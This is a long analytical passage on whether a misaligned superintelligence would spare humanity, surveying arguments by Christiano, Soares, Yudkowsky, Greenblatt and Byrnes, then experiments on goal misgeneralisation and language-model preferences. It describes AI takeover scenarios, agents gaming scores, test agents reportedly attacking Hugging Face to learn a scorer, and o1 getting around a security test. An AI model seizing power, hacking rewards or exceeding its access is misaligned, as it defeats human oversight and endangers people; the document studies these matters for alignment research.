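Rory Svarc's *Defending Alignment*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, criticises a paper by Cappelen and colleagues that argues from instrumental convergence to the destruction of humanity. Svarc accepts that many AIs may want power but, like Thorstad, objects that this doesn't show how much they would sacrifice to get it.

Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues would have to defend a much stronger claim to reach the conclusion. They would have to show that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power even if it destroys humanity is the AI's best way to achieve all its goals taken together.

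Svarc also complains that they never explain how a conflict of goals would lead to destruction. States have goals that conflict with those of many people, but this alone is no reason to expect states to wipe out humanity. The complaint applies less to Soares, whose reasons (fuel, lost sunlight and the threat of a rival) are the kind of explanation Svarc asks for.

The point about everything the AI wants is harder for Soares to answer. Svarc suggests that more capable agents may have more varied goals, which could include deferring to people, avoiding violence or respecting certain procedures. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument about a goal with a hundred parts. Having more parts makes it more likely that one of them leads the AI to want the Sun, but also that another gives some weight to the people who need sunlight.

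## One trillionth of the resources: whether slight concern would save humans

Sparing humans might take only a billionth to a trillionth of a powerful AI's resources, so even very slight concern for them could save them. For comparison, the world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, and a trillionth of that is $100. Christiano argues that people would spend far more than this on many things that hardly matter to them, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

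Christiano uses "kindness" to mean giving some share of one's resources to help whatever weak agents exist get what they want. Soares prefers "pseudokindness", because the ordinary word suggests much more. Christiano thinks humans would give weak agents well over a millionth of their resources. On the same scale, a millionth is $100 million a year, and one American animal charity, the ASPCA, spends more. So anyone who is sure an AI would give people less than a trillionth has to believe it will be at least a million times less pseudokind than humans.

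### One example of a kind mind

Like Svarc, Christiano thinks varied goals make some concern for people more likely. Human preferences are messy, and an AI's may be too, so concern for weak agents could arise in many ways. Training would also do little to remove a concern this weak, since acting on it uses almost no resources.

Humans are also the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they turned out to be slightly pseudokind. A critic might object that this reasoning picks out a trait because humans have it, then treats humans having it as evidence that other minds will too. People who concluded that AIs will like art because humans do would be making that mistake, since they only thought to ask about art because they like it. Christiano thinks kindness is different, because any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill them. Humans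 could still be an unusual sample if only a species that cooperates well can build an AI, because the builders would then be kinder than most minds.

Yudkowsky traces human kindness to a long list of accidents. For example, early humans needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact track of favours and relatives, and used empathy to predict one another. He thinks some aliens might have had similar luck but that AIs trained by current methods almost certainly won't. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the list. If ten independent factors each had an even chance of making a mind a little kinder, only one mind in 1,024 would miss all ten.

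That calculation assumes that something comparable happens to AIs. Christiano points out that developers train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and to behave in ways that people like. But he finds one opposing argument compelling, which is that evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness lowered the AI's scores, enough training would eventually remove it. He thinks considerations like these could lower the chance of slight kindness to 50% or somewhat less, but not to nearly zero.

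### Granting the wrong wishes

Soares accepts that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way, but he doubts that an AI would happen to choose that way. If it simply granted wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would survive what they wished for. It is also unclear what an AI would do for a baby, whose preferences are still forming.

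He doubts that even humans are pseudokind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understand friendship. If humans met a young alien civilisation, he guesses they would teach it about friendship instead of fulfilling its desires. An agent can therefore devote no resources to a goal that needs very few, if it always finds something slightly different that it likes better.

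Christiano replied that if most people tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated the help, they would try something else. You don't need a complete theory of what is good for someone to notice that she doesn't want you to kill her. Soares answered that he was worried about creatures who agree to each step but end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Teenagers might do this if they could commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy. Another participant suggested that anyone afraid of ruining the creatures could leave them alone.

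The exchange made Soares a little more willing to believe that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred. He put the probability of the general idea behind this at 1 in 1,000 or more. He remained much more doubtful that an AI would do right by people in a way they would recognise.

### Cows and cow-like things

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says the remaining horses survive because of people who like them. Christiano thinks this leaves out that people also care, a little, about the animals themselves and what those animals want. If people only liked how cows look, he argues, they would be just as happy with improved cow-shaped objects.

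People do kill enormous numbers of cows. Christiano explains that they gain something they care about by doing so, and that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. A commenter objected that people spend much more on eating animals than on protecting them, so a slight concern is no comfort if a stronger preference overrides it. This objection is fair for AIs that want something incompatible with human survival, but it matters less for an AI that would gain only a billionth of its resources by killing people.

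Soares expects that people with very advanced technology would change nature rather than preserve it as it is, perhaps to stop wild animals suffering or to suit their own tastes. An AI that cared about "something kinda like humans" might treat humanity the same way and end up with a copy that suited it better, which Soares doesn't count as sparing us.

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argues that if you value a particular thing, you have some reason to keep it even when you could replace it with something a little more valuable. Someone who only wants to maximize value would accept the exchange. Cohen had owned the same eraser for decades, and he wouldn't have swapped it for another of exactly the same shape and dingy colour, because he wanted the one with that history.

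In the formula for a coarse goal, *f* determines whether an agent will accept a replacement. If *f* only counts how many beings have certain properties, then replacing Alice with an equally good copy changes nothing, and a better copy is an improvement. An agent that values Alice herself needs an *f* that distinguishes her from a perfect copy. Since the copy has all the same properties now, *f* has to depend on the history.

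Whether an agent would accept a copy of a person has little to do with how many details it cares about. An AI might care about the position of every hair on Alice's head and still be satisfied with a copy. Another might care only about whether Alice herself is alive, which divides all histories into two classes, and refuse any copy.

Even a concern for particular people may not give them a life they want.

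| What the AI values | A good way to get it | Existing people |
|---|---|---|
| Beings of a human type | Make new beings that fit its concept of a human better | May die and have replacements |
| These people continuing to exist | Keep them asleep, or store scans of their brains | May never wake up |
| These people getting what they want | Leave them enough to live as they choose | Live |

Christiano's argument requires an AI with the concern in the last row. Cohen's argument makes sense of that concern and shows that it needn't be a confused version of wanting more human-like beings. But Cohen was writing about what people have reason to do, so we can't use his argument to predict what an AI would want.

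### Forty-one stones

Yudkowsky and Soares develop their reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book has a parable about aliens who care deeply about having the correct number of stones in their nests. In the supplement, they predict that at least one reader will carry 41 stones into the house just to show how many things humans can care about. They suspect that this readiness to adopt new values is a human quirk, perhaps a product of peer pressure and tribal life.

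Even if an AI did pick up billions of small preferences from its training data, including one for "free people getting what they want", Yudkowsky and Soares expect a bad result, because the AI's other preferences would interfere with this one. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them in some ways.

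They also list ways in which such an AI could interpret its preference:

- It grants every wish within a small budget, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity.
- It holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts nearly all living things equally as "people" and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.
- It moves everyone into a computer simulation and leaves them alone, and the first person to master the simulation becomes a permanent dictator.

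Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI with some human-like values very different from an AI that has all human values but gives them little weight. The second might give people a small but pleasant corner of the universe after satisfying its other desires. An AI with only some human values could leave out whatever makes that corner worth living in, just as the robot that cared only about *a* left nothing for *b*.

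The examples are good evidence that caring can go wrong in many ways, but not of how often it would. Yudkowsky and Soares say the examples aren't predictions. Humans survive in several of them, so they are better evidence that the future would be bad than that everyone would die. Christiano's point about unwanted help applies here too. People who had to live by the morality of the 2020s forever would complain, and an AI that cared about what they wanted would have a reason to listen.

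### A share of the budget or a price

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised a different problem. Suppose he values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and has no desire for variety. He will spend his whole fruit budget on peaches rather than put 1% of it toward apples. An AI could likewise place some value on humans and still spend nothing on them, if it always had a better use for the resources.

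Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up about a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for people even after learning what else those resources could do. The difference is enormous at the scale of the universe. Suppose that sparing humans takes one billionth of everything an AI could ever reach. An AI that values humanity as much as one extra star would not spare them, but an AI willing to give up two billionths of whatever it has would.

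| Stars within reach | Stars lost by sparing humans | AI that values humanity at one star | AI that will give up two billionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | Spares them | Spares them |
| 100 billion, about one galaxy | 100 | Doesn't | Spares them |
| 10²⁰, about a billion galaxies | 100 billion | Doesn't | Spares them |

Both AIs care about humans for their own sake, but the one that would give up at most a fixed amount of resources for humanity behaves like an indifferent AI once it can reach enough stars.

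The commenter thinks setting aside a fixed share of resources is a human habit that an advanced AI is unlikely to have. Greenblatt considers it fairly natural. He thinks even people with quite utilitarian views wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, because they don't judge an action only by how matter ends up.

Another commenter tried to estimate how inefficiently humans use matter. He roughly estimated that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable could, near the physical limits of computing, do more computation in one second than all of today's computers could do in about three billion years. Greenblatt asked what humans would do if they met aliens who wanted to stay on their planet and not become computers. He doubted that humans would do anything as bad as killing them.

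The commenter answered with an imaginary planet whose inhabitants sincerely believe that the best possible future is to build a paperclip maximiser and let it turn them and their children into paperclips. Many humans would want to stop them by force, which shows that human respect for others' wishes has limits. But the people who intervened would be trying to save the children, so it is an odd example of not caring about weaker creatures.

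### The question that divides them

Christiano and Soares agree that a completely indifferent AI with enough power would kill everyone, and that an AI with a small concern of the right kind probably wouldn't. They disagree about whether a superintelligence trained by something like current methods, but not successfully aligned, would still care enough about existing people and their wishes to give up around a billionth of its resources for them.

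The AI's concern would also have to last while the AI became more capable and thought about its values. Soares says in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care a tiny bit under those conditions is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano replies that he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care at all.

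Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks an AI of roughly human ability could have something like kindness, but that the concept would stop making sense to the AI as it learned more. He compares it to ancient people's concern for gods who lived in the sky. Their descendants stopped caring about the gods because they no longer believed in them, not because they had become cruel. An AI might similarly decide that "existing agents" and their "preferences" were confused ideas.

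Greenblatt finds it implausible that most humans would, after long reflection, want to kill people who wanted to go on living. Another participant argued that an AI with a little kindness would avoid any way of revising its values that led to results it found horrifying. This is Bostrom's argument that an agent has reason to protect its goals, applied to a good goal instead of a bad one. It works if the AI can foresee where its reflection will lead. But the example of the agent that learned its corridor had five cells shows how a change of model can alter a goal without the agent deciding to revise it.

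Competition could also eliminate an AI's slight concern for humans. If many AIs build successors and the ones that seize resources fastest spread most widely, those that use any resources to help people may gradually disappear. A patient AI could avoid this by growing as fast as its rivals and acting on its kindness later, but that wouldn't help people much if the Earth had become unliveable in the meantime.

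### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt puts numbers on several of these judgements. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs that take over have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that this motivation won't be enough, because the AIs are impatient, locked in competition, or never get around to acting on it. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is enough. After adjusting for AIs with stronger motives and AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity.

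He expects about half of all people to die, counting every cause of death. This is an average over scenarios in which nearly everyone dies and scenarios in which few do. He counts people as dead if an AI turns them into very different people without their informed consent, so his figure includes some of the warped futures that worry Soares.

The 85% estimate combines two different reasons for sparing people. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave only a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about keeping humans alive to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would provide the incentive, provided that the AIs responded to such offers and nobody offered more for something else. The trading partners might be aliens that the AI meets later, or agents it can never contact. Trade with the latter is called "acausal trade", where each side does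 what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same.

Most of Greenblatt's optimism therefore depends on an instrumental reason. The AI would keep people because a buyer might want them. A sceptical commenter pointed out that some buyers might prefer humans in stasis, unchanged since the takeover, and that an AI that didn't yet know who its buyers would be could store brain scans to keep its options open. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider as bad as death. But he had become less optimistic, and now put the chance that industrial growth kills most people at 35%, higher than his earlier estimate.

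All these figures are guesses, and Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort. The figures are useful mainly for showing where someone would have to disagree with him. A reader who thinks acausal trade is nonsense, as Soares is inclined to, would have to rely much more on the 35%.

### Byrnes's ruthless AI

Byrnes argues for a much lower number in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence.) An AI that could run a company for years or found a new science would need some way of finding actions that work, since random actions almost never would. Byrnes thinks there are only two practical ways to find them.

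An AI might have desires about the future and search for whatever actions will fulfil them, as reinforcement learning agents do. Byrnes thinks this makes an AI ruthless unless its designers go out of their way to prevent it. The goal "it's good if the human is happy" turns into maximising the probability that the human is happy, perhaps by forcibly drugging her, and "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying".

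The other possibility is imitation, in which a language model learns to predict what people write. Byrnes credits this with nearly all of the model's abilities. The model isn't ruthless by default because the people it imitates mostly aren't. But he doubts that imitation can take an AI far beyond what humans know. He expects that to reach superintelligence, developers will have to make language models search for results or invent another kind of AI that does, and that either one will be ruthless.

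Byrnes illustrates this by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asking whether they would produce anything like human science and industry. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks only a method that judged ideas by their results could work for so long, and that it would gradually replace what the models had learned from people.

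A commenter replied that humans also judge ideas by results, yet their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A model that imitated people well enough might copy those instincts along with the way people learn and invent. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between, at least not well enough to apply it to a completely new subject. His argument depends partly on this forecast about what language models can learn. The commenter also noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of language models' training. That could take them beyond human knowledge sooner than Byrnes expects, but through the kind of training he considers dangerous.

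The AI that drugs people isn't indifferent to them, since it has a terminal goal about human happiness, but it pursues that goal in a way they would hate. Byrnes's argument therefore supports Soares's worry about the wrong kind of concern more directly than it supports the claim that an AI would have no concern for humans. Byrnes still saw good reasons to expect a ruthless superintelligence unless someone makes a technical breakthrough (*Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, June 2026).

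### Would a curious AI keep us because we are interesting?

Elon Musk has suggested a goal that might lead an AI to protect people even if it felt no kindness toward them. In 2023, when he was starting the AI company xAI, he said that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. He argued that humanity is more interesting than planets and moons without people.

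Unlike a paperclip maximiser, Musk's AI has a terminal goal that values detail, so it wouldn't want to turn the Earth into identical objects. But an AI with enough power could compare humans with the most interesting thing it could make from the same matter and energy, such as thousands of new species or a long series of invented civilisations, rather than with bare rock. It would have no special reason to keep the detail that already exists, just as an agent that likes irregular rows of coins has no special reason to keep a row that somebody has already laid out.

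Musk could answer that the Earth holds a record of four billion years of evolution that nobody could rebuild, so an AI that didn't know what it would later want to study would have reason to be careful with it. This is a good argument for keeping records and samples, but that doesn't require eight billion living people, and the AI might find people more interesting in a war than in peace. It could also find humans interesting without leaving them free, as biologists do with the fruit flies they keep in bottles. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with a drive a little like curiosity that keeps a version of humanity it has edited to suit itself.

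## Coins, mazes and language models: what trained systems turn out to track

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give an AI concerns that only resemble the ones its developers wanted. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but researchers have run small experiments of the same kind. They train a system on examples in which two features always occur together, then separate the features and see which one the system follows.

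### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a large variety of levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

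This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded. The trainers had specified the reward correctly. Their *f* recorded whether the agent had reached the coin, but the agent's behaviour fitted an *f* that recorded how far right it was. In training, the agent could not satisfy one without satisfying the other, so the reward did not train it to distinguish them.

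Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so showing that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal requires more than naming a goal that fits its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues propose testing whether the agent's path is better explained by some goal or by an arbitrary rule. In a small gridworld, they calculated a probability of more than 99.9% that an agent walking efficiently to the goal's old position was goal-directed. For an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when they changed its starting square, the probability was about 7%. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

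To test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time. The agent also had a second component, the critic, which learned to estimate the value function during training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the critic and the part of the agent that chose its actions had learned to track different features, neither of which was the coin.

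Agents went for the coin much more often when its position was random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and others, repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level, and those agents could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that continued learning in the changed levels without information about reward.

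Variety was less effective in a maze where agents had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues first put the cheese in the top right corner, then placed it within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In both games, the trainers knew which two features they had to separate. Someone training an AI to care about people might not know which other features always accompany people in the training data.

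Another of their experiments shows an agent treating a means as an end. The agent earned reward only by opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

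### Colour, shape and the green channel

In a second maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting runs where it had to cross the line to reach it. This looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. In each experiment, the agents differed only in their random seed, which determined the network's initial settings and the mazes it trained on. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line.

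Computers store each image as a red, a green and a blue channel, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line on a black background by looking at either the red or the green channel alone.

| Choice | Agent that uses only the green channel | Agent that uses only the red channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem or red line | Sees only the gem | Sees both |
| Yellow gem or green line | Sees both | Sees only the gem |
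| Red line or green line | Sees only the green line | Sees only the red line |

If this is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. They generally did, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. But one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

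Changing only the random seed could change an agent's preference. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who tested a single agent could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the training method.

Many of these agents tracked a single channel of the image, so asking whether they followed colour or shape was the wrong question. The mazes are too simple to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the agents had little use for a richer concept. But the experiments show that a person can describe an agent's goal in everyday terms, predict its behaviour correctly in one test, and still be wrong about which feature it follows.

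### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Much of the newer work on what AI systems prefer asks language models to choose between written descriptions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, show a model two descriptions of the world and require it to answer A or B to say which it would prefer. Their 500 outcomes include receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeat the questions, swap the order of the options, and record how often the model chooses each one.

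They then look for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. To allow for inconsistent answers, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half at zero and rises towards 1. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the alternative has 0, and both variances are 0.25, the model should choose the parrot about 92% of the time.

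The researchers tested 23 models and found that the fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the pizza customer's.

The method can't easily identify indifference. Because the researchers present each pair of outcomes in both orders, a model that always answered A would choose each outcome half the time. Its results would look the same as those of a model that had compared the outcomes and rated them equally good.

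Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some situations as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. For example, one start might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time. A model that gives the endings utilities of 10 and 0, and values each start only for where it leads, should then give the starts utilities of 7 and 2. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities instead of realistic ones.

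This is good evidence that the models' rankings reflect which situations tend to lead to which outcomes, but weaker evidence that the models want those outcomes and have worked out how to get them. People usually write approvingly of situations that turn out well, so a model could learn the same ranking from what they write.

The most widely troubling results concern quantities. For each good, such as lives saved in a particular country, the researchers fit a curve

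U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the quantity. Finding the quantities at which two curves have the same height gives an exchange rate. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

### What a sentence leaves out

A sentence about receiving a parrot is a coarse description, because it omits the bird's age, its colour and the position of every atom in it. The researchers have therefore chosen an *f* before the model answers, and the answer shows at most how the model values a typical or average world that fits the sentence.

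If a model gives a talking parrot a utility of 10 and a silent one 0, and thinks half of all parrots talk, it would give a utility of 5 to a sentence that doesn't specify whether the parrot talks. A model that valued every parrot at 5 would do the same. The experiment's results would be identical for both, although only the first model values talking parrots far more than silent ones. A model may also fill in details that a sentence omits. For example, its choice between lives in two countries could depend on what it assumes about the people's ages or incomes.

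Rewording a language model's options partly tests whether its choices depend on the outcomes described. If two sentences describe the same possible worlds, a utility function over worlds has to give them the same value. When a model's choice changes with the wording, either the new words have changed its prediction about the world or the choice depends on the words themselves.

### How stable are the choices?

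*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested a model on the same countries as the exchange-rate experiment, using two answer scales. The model ranked some countries' lives above others on a four-point scale that required a preference, but its scores were more uniform on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. Forced choice can make near-indifference look like a preference, much as the agent that wanted exactly five heads still had to choose one arrangement.

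Details that seem irrelevant can also affect a model's choices. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much money a model would accept to make its user wait another hour. For most of the models, mentioning the user's gender changed the amount, but which gender it was made little difference. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that GPT-4o put a patient's drinking habits before age when it remembered earlier cases, and reversed the order when it didn't.

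*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) varied the setting in which a model answered. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Preferences about human life, animal welfare and the model's own survival changed the most. Preferences about world events changed the least, probably because some were as extreme as nuclear war. This suggests that a model may reliably rank catastrophe last without having a fixed exchange rate between lives.

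Some results depend less on wording. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested four models on a triage task, using prompts that said the user preferred to save either the young or the old. Each preference was phrased in ten ways. Most models that responded more strongly to one preference than to the other did so whatever the phrasing. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that answers to a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% across five wordings, while decisions in concrete scenarios varied by only 2.5%. The critics have shown that wording often affects models' choices, but they haven't shown that the choices are random.

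In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) offer another explanation for the inconsistencies. Suppose a model has one ranking, plus some random noise in its answers. If it usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Seven models violated this rule more than noise could explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose to sacrifice an athlete rather than an executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

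A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such a cycle. Imagine that a model answers each question from one of these three, chosen at random:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

A model that picks with equal probability among the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. When Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of rankings to models' choices in the car dilemmas, one model's choices required a single ranking and another's required the equivalent of nearly five.

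These rankings may not be competing sets of values. The same kind of violation occurred when the models compared the populations of cities and the half-lives of atoms. Those questions have right answers, so the different rankings there are more likely to be different ways of guessing. The models were also fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more consistent.

Checking whether a model's answers to different kinds of question are consistent is a harder test. If a model prices one item at $30 and another at $20, it should set the compensation for receiving the second instead of the first at about $10. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single utility function measured in dollars can reproduce such judgements, and concludes that they are inconsistent with one another.

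### Do models act on these preferences?

A model could rank outcomes consistently and never act on that ranking. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models. These utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant proposals, and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome high in some cases and low in others. Other language models judged the work without knowing how the writer had ranked the outcome.

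| Comparison | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The other two show that the models could change the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the change. The models may not have believed that an essay would save lives, and a goal can affect what an agent does without affecting how well it writes. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to treat fitted utilities as terminal goals. An agent with a terminal goal chooses actions for their expected effect on that goal, and these models showed no sign of doing so.

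### The task or its score

AI agents that carry out long tasks provide more direct evidence about goals. In training, completing a task and getting a high score usually go together, just as the coin and the end of the level went together. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's test agents seemed to have attacked the AI company Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

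An agent that cares only about its score has a coarse goal, because it is indifferent among all the ways of getting the same number. This could lead it to cheat, hide mistakes or disable whatever would reveal them. But the goal may also be very easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers give an AI what it wants in such cases, unless they catch it undermining their control.

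The essay compares such preferences to hunger. A hungry person can be perfectly decent, but nearly anyone would lie or steal if there were no other way to eat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests finding out how much is enough by offering the AI two options:

1. a guaranteed payment, such as a high score, perhaps with a bonus for good work
2. a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most, and otherwise a neutral outcome

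Developers adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the options, then provide that payment throughout its normal work. If all the AI's unintended preferences can be satisfied this cheaply, it has no reason to attempt a takeover unless its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep paying. At 90% confidence, the threshold is about 89%.

Giving an AI what it wants can make the first premise of the human-atoms argument false, because an AI that is already satisfied gains little from more matter or energy. This requires knowing exactly which feature the AI values. An AI that wants a high score on the current task is easy to satisfy, but one that wants high scores because they give it lasting influence over future models is not, and the two might behave identically in training.

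Redwood Research admits that satisfying an AI's easily satisfied preferences could leave its more ambitious ones driving its behavior. It also doubts the method would restrain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity. A first attempt to apply it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 didn't reveal much, because the model generally denied having such preferences. Its denials could be true, or it could have learned that developers disapprove of such preferences.

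### Why would an AI have fixed terminal goals?

Most arguments about paperclip maximisers rely on the assumption that an AI's terminal goals stay the same while its plans and beliefs change. In an online discussion, one participant asked why anyone should expect this. People can plan in many areas of life without one permanent, overarching goal, and they often welcome changes in their goals. If humans became so capable without fixed goals, perhaps an AI could too, and people might then be able to persuade it that it was wrong.

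The usual answer is that an agent with a goal has reason to protect it. The participant accepted this but pointed out that it doesn't explain how the agent gets a fixed goal in the first place. Others replied that unstable goals could become stable over time. One of them imagined Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want different things, so each has a reason to restrain the other. They might also agree to avoid fighting by becoming a single agent whose goals are a compromise between theirs.

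This plausibly explains why a capable agent might want to become more consistent, but it doesn't determine which goals survive, and a compromise could preserve a small concern for people. It also assumes that the agent remembers its other goals, sees them as rivals, and can do something about them. No one has shown that the mixtures Chawla and colleagues found meet any of these conditions, since a model could switch between rankings without any of them affecting the others.

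Another reply was that fixed goals are mainly a simplification, because an AI whose aims kept changing could still find resources and survival useful for most of them. This is reasonable if each aim lasts long enough for the AI to use the resources it gathers. An AI whose aims changed every minute would have much less reason to start a long project such as building a power station.

One participant preferred to think of values as a range of tendencies that different situations bring out. For example, when someone with ordinary moral habits first has to choose between charities, she may adopt a new principle, then restrict it where it conflicts with what she already cares about. If AIs learned values this way, their values could partly overlap with human ones, and a small difference wouldn't necessarily be disastrous. But the example describes how a thoughtful person might reason, so it can't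 show that training would produce the same process in an AI.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues more broadly against fixed goals. He says evolution gave organisms many partly independent mechanisms for choosing between actions, not a single utility function. Bitterness makes an animal spit out a berry, for example, while fear makes it run from a predator. These mechanisms often conflict, and he thinks this makes organisms more adaptable.

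Heylighen thinks language models have only "acquired preferences", learned from human writing and feedback. They have no body to maintain and no inherited drive to survive or dominate. They also learn facts and values together, so he thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. If somebody asked a model to design a more productive paperclip factory, it would not suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation.

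This is a good reason to doubt that a system trained on human writing would end up with a goal as simple as making paperclips. It doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about possible minds, not just language models. An AI can also have a reason to survive without inheriting a drive to do so, as the Pac-Man example showed. Developers also train models to achieve results, and this training can lead a model to choose steps that few people would have written down, as o1 did when it got around the fault in its security test.

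Heylighen's other main argument is that no agent could direct everything it does towards a single goal, because there are too many possibilities to examine. Even a chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. He argues that an agent needs many values to tell it what is relevant, so that it isn't overwhelmed. An AI that tried to remove every possible obstacle to making paperclips would have to deal with termites, sunspots, rust and endless other things.

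Chess programs have a single goal and play extremely well without examining every sequence of moves. They estimate which positions are promising and use these estimates as a means to winning. Heylighen accepts that computing power is very useful in chess, but expects it to help much less in the open world, where nobody can list all the moves. He may be right that this would prevent an AI from planning perfectly, but a paperclip maximiser would only have to find the obstacles worth removing.
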